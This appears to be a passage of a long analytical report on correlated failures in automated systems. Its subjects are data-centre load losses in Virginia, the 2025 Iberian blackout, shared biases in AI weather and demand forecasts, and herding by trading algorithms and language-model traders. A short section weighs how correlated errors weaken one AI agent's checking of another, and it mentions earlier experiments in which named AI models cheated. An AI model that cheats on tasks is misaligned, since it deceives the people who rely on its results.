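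PJM's data centres still had no binding ride-through standard when the third event came. Federal regulators had ordered NERC to write its first standards for data centres only six days earlier. The demand at risk was also large. Dominion's two northern Virginia clusters have maximum loads of about 4,250 and 2,190 MW, though they may not peak together. Across its whole region, PJM has about 10,000 MW of large computing load today and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030.

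PJM had seen this problem before with wind and solar plants, which used to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019. The problem has also occurred outside Virginia. CIGRE US National Committee (2025), an engineering association, lists a sudden loss of about 1,500 MW in Texas and one of 321 MW in Ireland.

### Why every site's log looks clean

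Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at AWS but wrote in a personal capacity, explains the slow response in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. A data centre's own log records a switch to backup power as a success, because the computers keep running. Leaving the grid costs the owner almost nothing, while losing a rack of servers is expensive, so engineers choose cautious settings. Companies then copy the same design from campus to campus.

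No one can detect this danger from a single site's log. Suppose 60 sites draw 25 MW each, and each has a 2% chance of switching to backup power on any given day. If they switch independently, an average of 1.2 sites do so each day, and the chance that ten or more do so on the same day is about one in three million. If they all respond to the same dips, the grid loses 1,500 MW of demand at once about seven times a year. Each site's log shows about seven successful transfers a year in both cases, so an analyst has to compare the transfer times across sites to tell the two cases apart.

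Protecting each site conflicts less with protecting the grid than this suggests. A battery can power the computers through a 60-millisecond dip and return them to grid power when the voltage recovers, which protects both the site and the grid. Most of the trouble in 2024 came from sites that stayed disconnected. Utilities can also help by spacing out their reconnection attempts. If Dominion had left more than a minute between rounds, a counter set to three dips a minute would never have reached three, although a line with a temporary fault might have stayed out of service longer.

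Changing the data centres is harder. Savalia says that some need only new settings, that others need equipment redesigns that could take years, and that some existing equipment can't ride through a fault.

### The Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 after similar feedback among power plants. More than 50 million people lost electricity, some for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no single root cause and called the event the first European blackout driven by excessive voltage.

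In the half hour beforehand, power had twice swung back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed the swings by cutting exports and connecting more lines, but this also raised the voltage. When the swings pulled the voltage low, operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. Then the following happened:

1. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. They ran at a "fixed power factor", which means that they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. By the estimate of Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, this removed about 100 MVAr of absorption (megavolt-amperes reactive, the unit of reactive power).
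2. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected. The plants behind it had been supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr.
3. At 12:33:16, the grid lost another 727 MW near Badajoz, and within two seconds a further 928 MW in several provinces.
4. At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Two seconds later their ordinary (AC) lines to France disconnected.

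Each lost plant stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at the others. Emergency systems then cut off customers automatically, as intended, but the systems' designers had mainly planned for a shortage of generation, and cutting demand can push voltage even higher.

Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the main grid there was at 417.9 kV, inside the normal European range of 380 to 420 kV. Albustami and Taha point out that protective relays often measure voltage inside a plant or its local network, where it can differ from the voltage control room operators watch. Some plants also had settings stricter than the rules allowed. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections broke the requirements, but that the panel could not explain most of the trips in the 928 MW group.

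Even with correct settings, some plants could disconnect as soon as voltage rose above the grid's permitted limit. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV on occasion, and these plants had to stay connected only up to that level.

### Did Spain have too little automation?

At 12:32, operators had connected only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity. They switched reactors by hand, and each decision took time. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only equipment that adjusts continuously to the voltage could have limited the rise.

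The timeline supports this finding. Voltage began to climb 57 seconds before the Granada trip, so automatic switches might have connected more reactors while that could still help. The next large loss came 19 seconds after the trip, which left operators almost no chance to diagnose the problem and respond by hand. The panel's simulations also indicated that larger reactive reserves could have prevented the cascade. Power Magazine lists automatic control of reactors among the recommendations. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a weaker version, in which operators would analyse the options and consider a common European approach.

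Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argues that automatic reactors would not have been enough by themselves because they can't replace the continuous voltage control that some power stations were obliged to provide. The company has an interest in directing attention to the power stations, but the panel also found that several conventional plants had fallen short. Renewable plants could also have helped control voltage, but Spanish rules did not require them to. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) says that the grid operator had already identified this gap and was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

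Spain therefore needed more automation that responds to the state of the grid, and better settings on the automation that protects individual plants.

### Do these cases count as masking?

The first Virginia event nearly fits this pattern. Backup power hid voltage dips from computer users, and grid operators had not anticipated how large a loss the same equipment could cause. There is no count showing that visible faults inside data centres had fallen, though the purpose of a UPS is to keep faults out of sight.

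The comparison with a site that has no backup power is less clear, because a deep dip might crash the site's computers and the grid could lose the demand anyway. But the owner would notice the crash and have a reason to complain or buy sturdier equipment. So the UPS mainly removed evidence, which is the weaker form of masking. The dip counters fit the strong form better, because they kept sites off the grid for hours after the voltage had recovered.

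The case for masking is weaker for the later events. After January 2025, anyone who read NERC's review knew that one line fault could remove more than 1,000 MW, though grid operators still lacked many sites' settings and could not predict how large the next loss would be. PJM (2026) quotes its head of system operations calling the pattern "unsustainable" after the third event. Slow rule-making explains that event better than masking does.

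The Iberian blackout does not meet the first condition, because nobody has shown that visible faults had been falling, and voltage had been growing more variable since about nine that morning. Some of the risk did go unmeasured, but not because automation had taken measurements away. Operators had no live view of the gap between the reactive power they needed and what power stations supplied, as pv magazine reports, and they could not see most rooftop solar panels, some of which disconnected as the voltage rose.

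## Do learned forecasts and controllers fail together in extreme events?

Many of Virginia's data centres disconnected from the grid together because their equipment reacted to the same voltage dips in similar ways. Similarly, learned models can make mistakes together when they share training data. Several leading AI weather models were trained on the same historical data, so an operator who consults all of them may get the same mistake several times. This matters most in a severe storm, when a reserve sized for ordinary forecast errors may be too small.

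### Why a good forecast can fail in a rare storm

A learned model fits a pattern to past cases. Suppose a region's electricity demand rises by 500 MW for each degree the temperature falls from 10°C to −10°C, and by 1,000 MW for each degree below that, because heat pumps can't keep up and electric heaters switch on. A model fitted to winters that never got colder than −10°C could learn the first rate perfectly. At −16°C its forecast would be 3,000 MW too low, and its past errors would not have revealed the problem. A model from another supplier, fitted to the same winters, would probably have the same error.

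Physics-based weather models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Those equations still apply when temperatures break records, but the models also contain approximations that can fail in extremes.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, studied this problem by training FourCastNet, an AI weather model, without strong storms. The full training data covered global weather from 1979 to 2015. For one version of the model, they removed the quarter of the data that contained tropical cyclones of roughly Category 3 or above. For another, they removed the same amount at random but kept the strong storms. They trained five copies of each version from different random starting points.

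They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. A cyclone is stronger when the air pressure at its centre is lower, and in these storms it fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa). Models trained on strong storms forecast these cyclones fairly well, though somewhat too weak. Models whose training data included no tropical pressure below 988 hPa rarely forecast one below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, these models predicted that it would weaken.

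The versions performed about equally well on everyday weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone tracks, so someone choosing between them on those results would have had no reason to avoid the dangerous one. Running all five copies would not have helped either, because none of their forecasts reached the lowest pressures observed.

However, an event that breaks a local record can still resemble events a global model has seen elsewhere. Sun and colleagues also trained models on data with strong tropical cyclones removed from just one ocean basin at a time. These models could still partly forecast strong cyclones in that basin, apparently because they had learned from cyclones in other basins. Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help, even though their pressures can be equally low, probably because different physics drives them.

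### How much does averaging help?

Forecasters often average several models so that their errors partly cancel. Suppose n equally good forecasts have errors that average zero, each with variance σ², and that the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of the sum contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

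For ten models, the variance of the average is 0.28σ² at ρ = 0.2 and 0.91σ² at ρ = 0.9. If each model has a standard error of 500 MW, the standard error of the average is about 265 MW in the first case and 477 MW in the second. Adding more models cannot bring the variance below ρσ².

A correlation between models' errors measured on ordinary days may not hold in extremes. Suppose that on one day in 100, each model's standard error triples to 1,500 MW and the correlation, ρ, rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The standard error of the average then rises more than fivefold, from 265 to 1,431 MW. An analyst who pooled all the days would calculate a correlation of only 0.26, because ordinary days dominate the data. The correlation on extreme days has to be calculated separately, and there may be very few such days to use.

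Averaging also does not remove a bias that every model shares. If ten models all miss 3,000 MW of extra heating demand at −16°C, their average forecast will also be 3,000 MW too low.

### Tests on record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models with the main physics-based model of ECMWF, the European weather centre. They collected cases from 2020 in which a place on land broke its own 1979–2017 record for that month. They found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind, although one heatwave could produce many cases in neighbouring places.

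The AI models were mostly more accurate than the physics model across all weather, but the physics model was better at forecasting record-breaking events at nearly every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near that record.

The AI models also tended to agree on when a record would be broken, which is weak evidence that they make errors on the same events. Zhang and colleagues interpreted the agreement as a sign of such shared errors, perhaps due to common training data. However, they correlated the forecasts, not the forecast errors, and two accurate forecasts would also agree.

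Two studies from October 2026 challenge the broader conclusion. The three AI models each gave a single forecast, and training had pushed them towards the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow has an even chance of 38°C or 42°C, a model that had learned the odds perfectly would forecast 40°C. When 42°C arrives and sets a record, that forecast looks two degrees too cool. A fairer test uses an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes.

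Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, ran this test on heat over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for two AI ensembles. During the July 2022 heatwave, all 50 physics-based forecasts for London were too cool 12 hours ahead, so forecasts can fail together even without machine learning.

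A simple statistical correction cut the physics ensemble's misses to 9–16%, although the AI ensembles still had better overall scores for extremes. Both approaches looked worse against readings from 5,778 weather stations. About half of the station records exceeded every AI forecast, and 62–63% exceeded every forecast from the uncorrected physics ensemble.

In the earlier storm example, the smaller reserve was enough only if the new model cut the storm error by at least 37.5%. For record heat, the typical error of the ensemble average was 1.4–2.9°C for the AI models and 2.8–4.1°C for the physics model, so an improvement of that size seems possible. But temperature is only one part of a demand forecast, and scoring only the days that broke records favours models that tend to predict temperatures that are too high.

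Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles on more extreme events. Two days ahead, the AI models improved on the physics ensemble's score by 18–34% for record heat and by 55–62% for temperatures at least two standard deviations beyond the old record. Results for extreme wind were mixed.

The heat figures should be read with caution because much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Only 28 cases passed the higher threshold, and many of them may have come from the same few heatwaves. In those cases, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 scored 17.9% worse than the physics ensemble. Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that changing the dataset used as the truth could reverse the ranking of single-forecast models on temperature records in 2020.

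Together, the two studies refute the claim that AI models generally can't forecast beyond a local record. They provide less evidence about events unlike anything in the training data, a case Sun and colleagues tested directly.

### The 2026 hurricane season

By 6 September 2026, Google DeepMind's model had given the most accurate track forecasts of any publicly available model that season. Its five-day errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

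Conventional models erred in the same direction in October, when they at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. DeepMind's learned model correctly forecast from the start that the storm would come ashore in the western Florida Panhandle (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

This success is compatible with the failure that Sun and colleagues found, because a dangerous storm can still resemble storms in the model's training data. Large-scale winds steer cyclones, and those winds are not rare. Unusual tracks may be harder to forecast. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that an older AI model, Pangu-Weather, beat physics-based models on typhoon tracks overall but did worse on rare sudden turns.

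The evidence of a shared weakness is clearer for peak wind speed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested two DeepMind models with different designs on cyclones from 2025. The newer model gave better track probabilities than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms compared. But both DeepMind models underestimated the strongest winds, by similar amounts at short and medium lead times.

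Both models' storms resembled those in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that understates cyclone winds. Both had first trained on ERA5, and later training on more detailed data had not removed the bias. The resemblance is what one would expect if two designs had learned the error from the same data, though it doesn't prove that ERA5 was the cause.

Developers can correct a bias once they know about it. ECMWF's own AI model badly underestimated hurricane strength, and a correction introduced in August cut the error to a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms. ECMWF had not yet applied the correction to its AI ensemble.

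The National Hurricane Center still relies on people to blend the models. Its operations chief told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). The centre's automated blend, which corrects each model's bias, gave the best forecasts of storm strength up to early September. Blending is a practical use of the correlation formula, since models with different faults are worth combining.

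### Electricity demand in extreme cold

Demand forecasts depend on weather forecasts, so neighbouring grids can make the same error. In December 2022, a severe freeze spread across much of the United States. Slides published by ESIG, an association of grid engineers, show that PJM's demand forecast for 8 am on 24 December, made the morning before, was 8.62% too low, a gap of more than 10,000 MW.

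The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in the central plains, made forecasts of peak demand that were off by 9%. A spokesperson told S&P Global that the operator lacked adequate historical data on extreme wind chill. It used software from two suppliers as well as its own system, so using more than one system did not by itself prevent the error. In Texas, an ERCOT executive said the cold had arrived "deeper and quicker" than national weather models forecast.

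Before Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, by contrast, PJM, ERCOT and MISO, which manages much of the Midwest's grid, all forecast too much demand. Their forecasts for the predicted peak hours were 5–12% too high, according to FactSet, a financial-data company. Monitoring Analytics (2026), PJM's independent market monitor, lists milder temperatures than forecast among the possible reasons for PJM's error. ERCOT's *Post Event Report Winter Storm Fern* (2026) mentions increased cloud cover.

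Forecasting too much demand wastes money, but forecasting too little can cause blackouts, so operators have a reason to overestimate. The two storms show that forecast errors can coincide across grids, but not that learned models made this more likely. The operators' figures don't separate learned forecasts from other methods, and a bad weather forecast would cause errors in both.

Monthly averages can hide these episodes. Smith and Kimmel (2026) report in *System Operations Report* that PJM's average hourly error was 1.73% in January 2026, and they later reported 1.44% for April, a much quieter month. But Enverus, which sells a competing forecast, puts PJM's average day-ahead error at 3.89% for 26 to 30 January. The two sources may calculate error differently, but the monthly figure gives little indication that the forecasts were so poor in one week.

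A learned forecast's range can also widen when conditions are unfamiliar, which warns operators. A 90% range should contain actual demand nine times out of ten. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) tested such ranges on the Texas winter storm of February 2021. A standard neural network's ranges contained actual demand 58.3% of the time, compared with 88.9% for a network designed to estimate its own uncertainty. The new network's developers ran the test, and it covered only one storm, but the result suggests that a learned model need not be overconfident outside its training data.

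AI weather models had forecast the same storm well, according to a 2026 talk by Zhang and colleagues. An accurate weather forecast therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate demand forecast, because people and buildings may respond to extreme cold in ways that aren't in the demand model's training data.

### What about learned grid controllers?

A controller acts on its mistakes, so it can push the grid further from the conditions in its training data. Its errors also add to those of other controllers. Suppose 100 batteries each have a controller whose output is typically wrong by 10 MW. If the errors are independent, their total output is typically wrong by 100 MW (10 × √100). If all 100 controllers run the same model and make the same 10 MW error, the total is wrong by 1,000 MW.

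Public evidence on how such controllers behave in unfamiliar conditions is scarce, so the argument that they would fail together rests mostly on evidence about forecasts.

Engineers could copy the cyclone experiment by training controllers in a simulator with the most severe faults removed, then testing them on those faults. Running several suppliers' controllers through the same test would show whether they make the same mistakes.

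A common safeguard is to hand control to fixed rules when a measurement leaves the range found in the training data. This would catch some unfamiliar conditions but miss new combinations of familiar values. For instance, very low pressure was common in FourCastNet's global training data, but pressure that low never occurred there together with the other features of a tropical storm. A check on pressure alone would therefore not have flagged the Category 5 cyclones.

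### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Companies that use AI agents to run cloud services may ask a second agent to check the first. This works best if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly accepts a bad repair 10% of the time. If p is that probability and ρ the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept it is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With independent errors this is 1%, but with ρ = 0.5 it is 5.5%.

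*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same answer. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The study found that errors were correlated, more strongly when the models shared a developer or base architecture.

More accurate models also had more similar errors, so a company that picks the two best models may get less independent checking than it expects. Some of this overlap may come from the questions, because certain wrong answers are closer to the truth and any good model is more likely to choose them.

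Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from repairing a live service, and models have advanced considerably since the study. Models from different developers can still behave very differently, as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 did in the cheating experiments described earlier.

### One better model or several different ones?

In an *algorithmic monoculture*, many organisations rely on the same model, so one error could affect all of them at once. Total losses may still fall if the shared model is much better than the alternatives.

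Suppose ten utilities can either use separate forecasts, each of which fails independently in 10% of storms, or share a better one that fails in 2%.

| | Ten separate forecasts | One shared forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given utility's forecast fails | 10% | 2% |
| Average number of failures per storm | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chance that all ten fail in one storm | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 50 |

If ten simultaneous failures cost ten times as much as one, the shared forecast cuts the average loss by 80%. If the costs of smaller groups of failures simply add up, the shared forecast raises the average loss only when ten simultaneous failures cost more than 50 times as much as one. That could happen on a power grid, because a utility that runs short can normally import electricity from its neighbours, but not when they are all short too.

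The table also overstates the benefit of separate forecasts because it assumes they fail independently. Real forecasts share weather data and often historical data, so they would fail together more often. Replacing a much better model with several mediocre ones that have similar faults would be a poor choice.

Operators can often keep a second, different model alongside the best one. Suppose the best model has a standard error of 250 MW and a physics-based alternative has one of 400 MW. With the right weights, averaging the two forecasts reduces the error as long as the correlation ρ between their errors is below 250/400, or 0.625. At ρ = 0.2, giving the weaker model 23% of the weight lowers the standard error to 229 MW. The gain on ordinary days is modest, but the second model could help much more in a storm unlike any in the first model's training data.

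This is the strongest reason to keep physics-based models even when they perform worse on average. Zhang and colleagues recommend funding physics-based and AI models and running them in parallel. The two are not fully independent, though. As Wessel and colleagues note, most AI weather models still start from an estimate of the current atmosphere that a physics-based system helps to produce, so an error in that estimate can spoil both forecasts.

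## Does automated trading make markets look more liquid than they are?

A financial market's spare capacity consists of standing orders, which are open offers to buy or sell at a stated price. Most trading firms have no duty to keep these orders in place in an emergency, and they have the strongest reason to cancel them when other people most want to trade.

### A narrow spread over a thin market

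*Liquidity* is the ease of turning an asset into cash, or cash into an asset, quickly and cheaply. Liberty Street Economics, a research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measures it in three ways:

- The *bid-ask spread* is the gap between the highest price at which anyone offers to buy and the lowest at which anyone offers to sell.
- *Depth* is the quantity on offer at or near those prices.
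- *Price impact* is how far a trade of a given size moves the price.

Suppose the highest offer to buy a share is $99.99 and the lowest offer to sell is $100.01. Automated firms placed the buy orders at the top three prices in the table, and slower investors placed the other two. On a tense day, the automated firms cut their orders to a tenth of their original size but leave their prices unchanged.

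| Buy orders at | Shares on a calm day | Shares on a tense day |
|---|---|---|
| $99.99 | 5,000 | 500 |
| $99.98 | 5,000 | 500 |
| $99.95 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| $99.50 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| $98.00 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The spread is two cents on both days. Measured against the $100 midpoint, selling 100 shares costs $1 on either day, and selling 10,000 shares costs $150 on the calm day. On the tense day, the seller of 10,000 shares uses up the first four rows and has to sell the last 4,000 shares at $98, so the sale costs $10,065, 67 times as much as on the calm day. A small investor would notice no difference between the two days, and neither would a regulator who tracked only the spread.

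### Why market makers pull back together

A market maker offers to buy and sell all day and earns the spread, the difference between its buying and selling prices. It loses money when the price moves before it can change its offers or resell what it has bought. Software updates offers faster than a person can, so an automated market maker can accept a narrower spread.

It still has to limit its losses. Let σ be the typical price move in the time it needs to resell its shares, and B the typical loss it will accept. The most shares it can safely offer to buy is then:

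Q = B/σ

With B = $1,000, a firm can offer to buy 10,000 shares when σ is 10 cents but only 1,000 when σ is $1. If ten firms follow this rule, they all cut their offers at the same time, from a combined 100,000 shares to 10,000, even though no firm is copying another. Each sale then moves the price further, which raises σ and cuts the offers again. Some firms also stop trading when the price moves past a preset limit.

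These limits keep firms solvent. Human dealers also withdrew from trading, and many stopped answering their telephones in the crash of October 1987. Automation makes the withdrawal faster.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close 348 points down (MarketWatch, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*, 2010). *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), a joint inquiry by the two main US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, traced the fall to one large sale on a day when investors were already nervous.

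A fund manager wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. They were worth about $4.1 billion, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the manager used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size had taken the same trader more than five hours.

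The inquiry reconstructed what happened next, in US Eastern time:

1. From 2:32 pm, high-frequency traders, whose software trades many times a second, bought some of the contracts. They accumulated about 3,300 and then began to sell.
2. They passed contracts rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster.
3. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
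4. Buy orders for the E-mini shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.
5. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price then began to recover.

The selling algorithm followed a fixed rule, with no learned model, that in effect treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more. The rule was wrong because most of the extra volume came from firms that did not want to hold the contracts.

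The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many market makers' systems had paused automatically because prices had moved past preset limits. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below the securities' values moments earlier.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues later found, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), that high-frequency traders in the E-mini did not change how they traded as prices fell, which complicates the idea that they withdrew from the market. They had never held large positions, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts on any day. This suggests that even before the crisis, the market could absorb less selling than its trading volume implied.

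Some of the visible orders were also fake. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to spoofing, or placing orders while intending to cancel them. Researchers disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

### April 2025 and the summer of 2026

The market for US government bonds came under strain after the United States announced unexpectedly high tariffs on 2 April 2025. Insight Investment, an asset manager, saw bid-ask spreads on government and corporate bonds grow two to three times wider. It also cited a JP Morgan indicator that showed the thinnest market depth since the regional banking crisis of 2023. Liberty Street Economics found that spreads on government bonds widened much less than in March 2020. Its *Treasury Market Liquidity Since April 2025* (2026) reports that liquidity recovered quickly once the government withdrew some of the tariffs, and remained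 fairly stable until at least February 2026.

These accounts don't blame automated trading. According to MNI's *Treasury Market Trading Stayed Orderly In April*, the Federal Reserve suggested that hedge funds might have added to the volatility by selling bonds bought with borrowed money, but it had little data on the amounts.

The episode offers a rough test of whether automation is masking fragility. If automation had made this market more fragile over the years, a given rise in volatility should now reduce liquidity more than it used to. Liberty Street Economics' *How Has Treasury Market Liquidity Fared in 2025?* (2025) found that the relationship between volatility and liquidity was similar to what it had been in the past. This is evidence against growing fragility, but only in one market, and it can't show how that market would cope with a larger shock.

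Evidence on 2026 is thinner. Future Nexus, a commentary site, cites news reports that a heavily indebted investment fund, Situational Awareness, had to sell its public holdings that summer when its bets on AI companies lost value at the same time. Other investors had bought similar assets after reading the same investment argument. Future Nexus says this "required no autonomous agent". People can crowd into the same trade without software, so if AI traders did the same in the future, that would not by itself prove that AI was the cause.

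### Traders that learn by trial and error

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated two traders who know an asset's true value. Each used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation. The traders earn more if both hold back than if both compete hard, because competition pushes the price towards the true value and shrinks their profits.

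Each experiment ran 1,000 times, and every run continued until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods. The programs learned to hold back without communicating, in two ways. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored news about the asset's value, each program used the last price to judge whether the other had traded aggressively. If so, it traded aggressively itself for a while, which worked as a punishment. When random trading was heavy, both programs learned from a few unlucky losses to avoid aggressive trading, and rarely tried it again.

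Under both mechanisms, more collusion meant lower liquidity and less accurate prices. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that "collusion" implies a secret agreement, which the Wharton paper says is absent. This objection concerns the word more than the result. But the result doesn't fit well with the idea that automated trading hides fragility, because the market becomes less liquid on ordinary days, when anyone can measure it.

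The second mechanism can also cause a sudden run. Suppose withdrawing money from a fund always pays 1, while staying invested pays 3 four times in five and nothing otherwise, an average of 2.4. A program initially estimates that staying pays 1.5, and each time it stays, it averages its old estimate with the latest payoff. If it gets nothing the first time, its estimate falls to 0.75. Because this is less than 1, the program now withdraws, and its estimate will remain too low unless it experiments with staying again.

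In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a simulated investment fund. The Q-learning investors all withdrew even when the fund was strong enough to survive, whereas investors based on language models never withdrew from a strong fund. When the fund's condition was middling, the outcome was hard to predict because identical language models with identical instructions predicted different behavior from the others. Giving each language model its own imperfect information about the fund made their decisions more alike, but the Q-learning investors ignored such information.

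Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of share trading volume in the United States and other major markets. Programs like those in the simulation may account for a smaller share, because a firm can use a learned model to predict prices but fixed rules to decide when to trade and when to stop.

### Do language models follow the herd?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 32 finance professionals. Each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees how others have traded, and decides what to do. Traders who ignore a good clue to follow the crowd can start a bubble.

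Four language models from 2024 and 2025 made decisions that fitted their own clue 61–97% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models ignored their clue and relied on the trading history in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people, and in those cases the models traded against the trend. They could rely too heavily on their own clue, since other people's trades also contain information. When the researchers told them how to maximise profit, the models gave more weight to past trades but still tended not to follow the crowd.

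In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that simply responded to a wrong price. The remaining part was more similar between more capable models, and models from the same company were not significantly more alike than others. Because of this similarity, even a very large group of models would have about half the variance of a single one. The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because the 21 pairs compared came from only seven models.

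As the same researchers replaced random traders with language models in a simulated market, prices followed the asset's true value more closely. The researchers then showed every model eight comments per round claiming that the official estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. With these comments, the average pricing error when only language models traded was five to seven times as large as when only random traders did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

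This shows how a shared error can turn a stabilising group of traders into a destabilising one. But the comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the models may have been following instructions as much as herding. The simulated market maker always quoted a spread of 0.5%, so liquidity could not vanish as it did in the 2010 flash crash.

The two experiments can both be right. Models that rely heavily on their own information won't copy one another's trades, but they will still trade in the same direction if they all receive the same false information. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model traders, found no study that had measured herding among them in live markets.

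### What the official assessments say

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the whole financial system. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), it expressed concern that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. The Star reported in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) that by April 2026 the Bank was planning tests of herding that could deepen a sell-off.

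In June 2026, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this "could change quickly". Breeden asked whether markets might need a kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announced a joint simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to compare language-model fund managers with rule-based ones. The launch notice contained no results.

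The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed indicators for tracking the use of AI. According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the board considered correlations between markets "particularly difficult to monitor", partly because data are scarce. Oezcan (2025), a member of the board's secretariat, called the growth in AI use "not yet transformational".

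Adrian, of the International Monetary Fund, asked supervisors to get a clearer view of the risks from synchronised trading strategies. *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026), a German news report from July, reports that he also warned of herding and flash crashes.

All these institutions consider correlated AI trading a plausible danger, but none has shown that it has already caused a crisis. They may also be occupied with more immediate worries. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026), which covers the Bank of England's July 2026 financial stability report, highlighted cyber attacks and the high share prices of AI companies as the AI risks.

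### Are lower costs worth an occasional crash?

Automated trading has made ordinary trades cheaper. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) used the New York Stock Exchange's staggered introduction of automatic price quotes in 2003 to separate the effect of algorithmic trading from other changes. More algorithmic trading narrowed spreads on large companies' shares, although the quantity on offer at the best price fell.

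If automation saves investors one cent a share in a market that trades 100 million shares a day, they save about $250 million a year, or $2.5 billion over a decade. A flash crash that cost them $1 billion once in that decade would still leave them better off. Buyers also gain much of what panicked sellers lose. The calculation changes if a crash makes banks or funds fail, because the losses then spread beyond the people who chose to trade.

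*Circuit breakers*, which pause trading after a sharp price move, can reduce the cost of a crash without giving up the savings from automated trading. The five-second pause in 2010 gave buyers time to return. US regulators later introduced price bands for individual shares, and in March 2020 a market-wide breaker stopped share trading for 15 minutes on each of four days.

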